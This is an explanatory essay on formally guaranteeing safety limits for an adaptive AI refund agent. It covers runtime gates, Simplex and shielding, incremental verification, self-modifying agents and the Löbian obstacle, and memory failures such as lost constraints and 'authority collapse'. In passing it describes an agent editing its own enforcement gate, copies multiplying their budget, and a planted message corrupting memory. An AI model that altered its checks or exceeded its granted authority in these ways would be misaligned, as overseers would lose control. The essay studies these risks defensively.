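People still have to check the statement. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct at first glance. It states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers if $n$ is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. The post also examines 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

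The false version of Fermat's theorem would cause no lasting harm, because no proof of it could pass the checker. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the shop's database stores prices in cents and refunds in dollars. The $100 order has a stored price of 10,000, and the condition $r + u \leq p$ is still inductive. The checker would accept the proof, and the agent could refund $10,000.

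## Keeping invariants true while the system changes

The proof that $r + u \leq p$ (refunds paid plus refunds approved never exceed the price) covers one version of the gate and one description of its environment, and adaptation can change either.

| Change | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|
| The shop retrains the model or edits its instructions | None, because the proof covers every action the model could propose |
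| An engineer rewrites the gate to make it faster | The proof applies to the old code, and the new code may not preserve the condition |
| The payment company changes its service so that a cancelled refund can still go through | One of the assumptions is now false |
| A developer adds a tool that issues store credit | Every step still preserves the condition, but the condition no longer limits what a customer can receive |

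Engineers can protect an invariant in a changing system by enforcing it in a part that doesn't adapt, allowing only changes that can't break it, checking it again after each change, or having the system prove that its replacement is safe.

### Keeping the guarantee outside the part that adapts

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program works but can't prove that a much faster one does. They run the fast program inside a small verified component that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or modify them. The component then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person took its place.

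The Simplex architecture applies this to machines that move. An unverified advanced controller normally steers, and a verified decision module can hand control to a simple, verified baseline controller. The handover must happen while the system's state is still recoverable, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as a state from which the baseline controller can keep the system in recoverable states. An aircraft one second from hitting a mountain is not in a recoverable state, even though it has not crashed yet.

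Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. It has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the Boeing 747, a design with more than 25 years of use. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. A fallback can also be very simple. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

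Shielding works out in advance which actions to forbid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and up to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. After each switch, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because if it opened at 94 and nobody used any water, the level could reach 100 before the valve could close.

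To find such cases, a program treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. The game for the tank has 602 states. The program starts with all the states that satisfy the rules and removes any in which the environment can leave the controller without a safe action. It repeats this until there is nothing more to remove. The controller can stay safe forever from any state that remains. The shield forbids an action only if it might lead out of the remaining set, so it restricts the controller as little as possible.

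### A proof that covers any policy

The same reasoning gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model. Let $W$ be a set of states in which the invariant is true. Let $N(s,a)$ be all the states that could follow action $a$ in state $s$, according to the engineers' description of the world. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. The system starts in $W$.
2. The gate permits $a$ in state $s$ only if $N(s,a) \subseteq W$.
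3. Every state $s$ in $W$ has a fallback action $b$ with $N(s,b) \subseteq W$, and the harness takes it whenever the gate refuses.
4. The state that actually follows is always in $N(s,a)$.

Suppose the system is in $W$ and the model proposes an action. If the gate permits it, the next state is in $W$ by assumptions 2 and 4. If the gate refuses, the harness takes the fallback, and the next state is in $W$ by assumptions 3 and 4. Since the system starts in $W$, it stays there, and the invariant is true at every step.

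The proof does not depend on how the model chooses its actions. The policy (the rule for choosing actions) can be random, change in the middle of a run or come from an attacker. The shop could replace its model every day without repeating the proof.

### Testing the assumptions on the refund agent

A new order starts with $r = u = 0$, but older orders may not. If the shop installs the gate in June and sets every total to zero, a customer who received $60 in May could get another $100.

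The gate also needs an accurate record of the system's current state. Totals are easy to track, but an approval given as a sentence, such as "fine, but only for the lamp", is harder. *MENTOR* (2026), which applies shielding to language models' tool calls, adds a labeler that turns such text into facts for its fixed rules. If the labeler mistakenly records approval for the whole order, the gate will rely on that error even though its rule is correct.

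For the refund limit, the fallback is to do nothing, which changes neither total. Doing nothing isn't safe for a rule with a deadline. If the shop must answer every claim within 48 hours and staff need up to 8 hours to take one over, the harness has to hand it over by hour 40. On a busy day when staff need 20 hours, a claim handed over at hour 40 would miss the deadline.

Checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In one of their case studies, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft.

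The proof also requires that the agent can't alter the gate. A coding agent with access to the shop's software might edit the gate while cleaning up the code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a program that can rewrite all its code can rewrite any safety rule stored there and the code that enforces the rule. Unconditional protection therefore requires a boundary that the program can't write to.

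The description of the world is probably the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose a developer adds a tool called `issue_store_credit`. The agent refunds $100 to the customer's card and then issues $100 in credit. The total $r + u$ never exceeds $100, so the invariant stays true, but the customer has received $200.

The shop can fix this by also counting the credit issued or approved, $c$, so that the condition becomes $r + u + c \leq p$. Adding a second gate that caps credit at the price would not be enough, because each gate would allow $100, for a total of $200. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes more generally that protecting each component separately doesn't secure properties of the whole system, because the components interact.

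The gate could also refuse any tool that nobody has described to it. This would block store credit until an engineer had extended the condition. But an agent that writes and runs its own programs can cause effects that don't appear in the name of any tool. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and infers its effects from the program's requests to the operating system. Its policy is written in Lean, so the researchers can prove, for example, that it prevents network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. With one policy for all tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and had a false-alarm rate below 5%. Such a system could detect that a script had contacted the payment company, but somebody would still have to specify which requests create store credit.

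Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a violation can occur only after the environment does something the description ruled out. The shop can watch for these events, such as a refund in the payment company's ledger that the gate never approved, and have the gate stop paying when one occurs.

### Permitting only changes that can't break the property

Some changes preserve a property by their nature. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, studied agents whose explicit plans list the actions allowed in each state and the state that follows each action. In her example, two rovers collect samples on another planet and pass them to a lander. One rule forbids the rovers from delivering samples while the lander is transmitting to Earth.

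A plan satisfies a rule if every sequence of actions it allows does so. Let $L(S)$ be the set of sequences that plan $S$ allows. Deleting an action, or narrowing the conditions for it, can only remove sequences, so the new plan $S'$ has

$$L(S') \subseteq L(S)$$

If every sequence in the larger set follows the rule, so does every sequence in the smaller one. So when the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete the transmit action without a new check. The shop can likewise remove a tool or lower the agent's limit from $50 to $30 without risking a breach of the refund limit. Adding a tool or raising a limit may add sequences that break the rule.

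Gordon also considered changes that redirect an action, such as keeping the agent in its current state instead of moving it on. If the change makes no new action or state reachable, it can't break a rule that forbids something, but it can break a rule that requires a response, because the agent may repeat the same steps forever. If the refund agent keeps asking for more photographs instead of paying, it will never refund too much, but the customer may wait forever. When several agents adapt separately, only deleting and narrowing are safe without a new check.

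Deletion can still leave the agent at a dead end, which Gordon's theorem doesn't cover because it applies only to sequences that continue forever. If the shop removes `pay_refund`, the theorem still holds, but the agent may get stuck with a valid claim unpaid. Gordon therefore requires a separate check that the new plan isn't useless.

This approach is hard to apply to a language model, because deleting text from its instructions can add behaviour. If a manager removes the sentence "never promise money before approval", the agent may start making such promises. Retraining can add and remove behaviour at the same time. The approach suits the parts of the harness where the options are explicit, such as permissions, limits and the tool list.

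*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) similarly recommends that agents gain no authority by writing their own tools. The refund agent could write a routine that looks up an order, requests approval and pays, as long as each call still goes through the gate. According to the paper, how to check the combined behaviour of such routines is an open problem.

Copying an agent can also increase the total authority it was given. Suppose the shop makes ten copies of an agent, each with the original's daily budget of $1,000. Every copy stays within its limit, but together they can spend $10,000 a day. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) addresses this kind of problem. It treats a proof about an agent's code as one input to the decision about the agent's authority, not as a substitute for that decision.

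### Checking again after each change

A change that adds options requires a new check, but may not need a whole new proof. If a plan newly allows an action on an existing transition, Gordon's method for invariants checks only that action. She tested this on three agents with 45 states each, whose combined plan had 91,125 states. A full check took 0.2 seconds on average, and the partial check took two millionths of a second.

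For rules that require a response, the difference was far larger. The full check took 48 minutes, and the partial check took six millionths of a second. But half of the partial check's verdicts on these plans were false alarms. It never accepts a harmful change, so an agent can respond to an alarm by trying a different change.

The proof about refunds has the same structure. When a new tool adds another kind of step, the engineer only has to check that this step preserves $r + u \leq p$. Issuing store credit changes neither $r$ nor $u$, so it passes the check even though the customer can still receive $200. Rechecking the old condition doesn't reveal that it is now the wrong condition to check, because it leaves out store credit.

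Neural networks are harder to recheck than explicit plans because retraining changes weights throughout the network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the structure of the old proof. The verifier calculates a range for the output and considers a unit's two cases, active and inactive, separately only when the range is too wide to show whether the property holds.

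In a small example from Ugare and colleagues, the verifier must show that a certain quantity never falls below zero. Its first calculation gives a lower limit of −7, which is inconclusive. It then splits the problem four times and proves the five resulting cases, for a total of nine calculations. When the weights change slightly, starting over takes another nine calculations, while starting from the five final cases takes five. Removing splits that helped little in the original proof reduces this to three calculations.

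On average, this made verification 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The new network must have the same architecture as the old one. The speedup depends on the two networks behaving similarly, so it will probably shrink after heavy retraining.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses work between related questions about one network, by storing combinations of cases that the verifier has already ruled out. Reuse doesn't always save time, however. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined a method that stores a range of values partway through the network from which the property is known to follow. If a later question stays within that range, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In a simplified form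 of their model, the speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + c - \rho\,(L-k)/L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $k$ is the layer where the verifier looks for a match, $\rho$ is the share of questions that match, and $c$ is the extra time the method takes, as a fraction of ordinary verification time. With seven layers, a comparison at the second and 10% extra time, the method is 1.35 times as fast as starting over if half the questions match, but about 3% slower if only a tenth match. Das and colleagues observed such slowdowns. Their networks had seven layers of 200 units, far smaller than a language model, so the shop can't recheck its model this way.

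### Agents that rewrite themselves

Developers of agents that change their own code therefore rely mostly on tests. According to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, the Darwin Gödel Machine lets coding agents modify their own code and keeps successful variants in an archive. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) keeps the model unchanged and lets the agent write new rules for itself, but retains a rule only if measurements support it.

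A benchmark measures only what its designers included, and its scores may predict later progress poorly. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between how well a coding agent scores and how much it can later improve itself.

Repeated testing also weakens each test. A variant that makes a mistake in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If a system tries 100 such variants and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

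$$1 - (1 - 0.99^{300})^{100} \approx 0.993$$

The more variants the system tries, the more likely it is to accept a bad one that did well by chance. The shop can reduce this risk by retesting the winner on cases that weren't used to choose it.

The evidence is much stronger where an exact checker exists. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own methods for proving theorems. The agents can edit a workspace but not the fixed software that runs Lean and records the results, so Lean alone determines whether an agent has solved a problem, however the agent changes itself. The shop could use this arrangement for its refund limit, but not for the agent's judgement about whether a customer's lamp arrived broken, because no comparable program can determine that.

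### Having the system prove that its successor is safe

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a more ambitious system that can rewrite any part of itself, including its checker. Its first program contains axioms about its hardware, its own code and its goal, and a procedure that searches for proofs. The system makes a change only once it has proved that doing so serves the goal better than continuing to search.

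In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he adds that the axioms include whatever is known about the environment, and that a rewrite may destroy the proof searcher. An operator who wants the checks to continue would have to include that requirement in the goal. The axioms could also be incomplete, just as the description of the refund tools was incomplete before somebody added store credit.

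In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical problem that arises when the successor will find its own proofs. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal theory $T$, that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that uses the same rule and theory. The agent can easily prove that the successor will act only when it has a proof. But it can't list all the successor's future actions, so it also needs the general principle that whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe.

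Let $P$ be the statement that a particular action is safe, and write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". The agent needs $T$ to prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for every such action. Löb's theorem rules this out in all but the trivial cases:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". The theorem implies that $T$ can prove that its proofs of $P$ are reliable only if it can already prove $P$. The agent would have to prove in advance that each of the successor's actions is safe, which defeats the purpose of having a successor that reasons for itself.

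The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. If $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, then adding "not $P$" to $T$ as an axiom gives a larger theory that proves that $T$ doesn't prove $P$. The larger theory therefore proves its own consistency, because deriving a contradiction from "not $P$" in $T$ would prove $P$. By Gödel's result, the larger theory must be inconsistent, so $T$ does prove $P$.

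The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory whose reliability $T$ can prove. But that successor could only approve one with a still weaker theory, so each generation could prove less than the one before. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the failure to establish this kind of trust the Löbian obstacle. A "tiling" agent produces successors like itself, as identical tiles cover a floor.

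The obstacle may be specific to agents that demand proof. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of outcomes). They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before receiving its information. These results concern idealised agents, and nobody has used them to certify a real one.

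The shop doesn't need to solve this problem if a fixed copy of Lean's checker confirms the proof for each new gate. The shop trusts the checker because people have examined it, so the checker doesn't have to prove its own reliability. The drawback is that people have to approve any change to the checker or the condition.

### Memory, the most common change

Most current agents adapt mainly through their memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the harness record what happens in each transfer of information between the prompt, the saved history, the long-term memory and the outside world. It lists eight kinds of transfer, including reading a tool result, condensing the history, writing to memory and undoing a step. A transfer can let in unchecked content, lose information while rewriting it, or restore only part of an earlier state.

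Condensing the history is a common way to lose information. Suppose a customer starts by writing, "Please don't refund my old card, I've cancelled it." After a long conversation, the harness replaces the history with a summary that reads, "Customer wants a refund for a broken lamp." The agent then refunds the old card because the customer's request is no longer in its context. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on a benchmark called ConPACT, in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Extracting the constraints separately and pinning them in the prompt preserved most of them.

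When long-term memory is rewritten, it can keep a statement but lose the limits on it. For example, staff member 12 approves one $100 refund for one broken lamp, but after several rewrites the memory may contain "staff approve refunds for broken lamps". Shah and Kathrotia call this authority collapse and cite a study that found it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also concludes that preserving a memory's content doesn't make the memory safe to reuse.

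Undoing a step can also leave behind data that affects later decisions. Shah and Kathrotia cite another study in which a server kept its KV cache after the harness had abandoned part of a run. The leftover entries changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the cache corrected every case. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open over many turns.

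Enforcing the invariant outside the part of the system that adapts prevents many of these failures. If the gate stores $r$, $u$ and the approvals in its own database, no summary can change them. The database must also record how many times the agent has used each approval, since a retry or an undone step could otherwise let the agent use A-83 twice. Many operators lack this kind of separate enforcement. One study that Shah and Kathrotia cite found that 84% to 96% of the security rules in coding agents' instruction files had no matching control in the harness.

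Constraints that customers express in their own words are harder to protect, because a program can't list them in advance. Shah and Kathrotia therefore record the constraints before and after each summary and use a model to check whether any have disappeared. They tested their recorder on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a lost constraint or a reused approval.

| What the log contains | Faults detected | False alarms | Faults traced to the right step |
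|---|---|---|---|
| Standard events in the agent's lifecycle | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All transfers, with fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All transfers, with fixed and model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed checks missed only lost constraints where no identifier, such as an order number, had disappeared. Recording a transfer and running the checks typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the average record was about 500 bytes.

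The comparison favours the new recorder, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault they had designed it to detect, and the other logs lacked the fields needed to detect them. The results are good evidence that a log of tool calls can't show what an agent has forgotten, but weaker evidence of how many failures the recorder would catch in ordinary use.

Shah and Kathrotia haven't tested the recorder on live agents in production. They also say nobody has measured what the model-based check for lost constraints costs to run, or how many lost constraints it finds in real failures. For agents that work from screenshots, nobody has measured how many constraints survive when the harness condenses the history. No common benchmark exists for attacks that combine several of these failures. For example, a planted message might trigger a summary that drops a rule, then enter long-term memory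 and cause a wrong refund in a later run.
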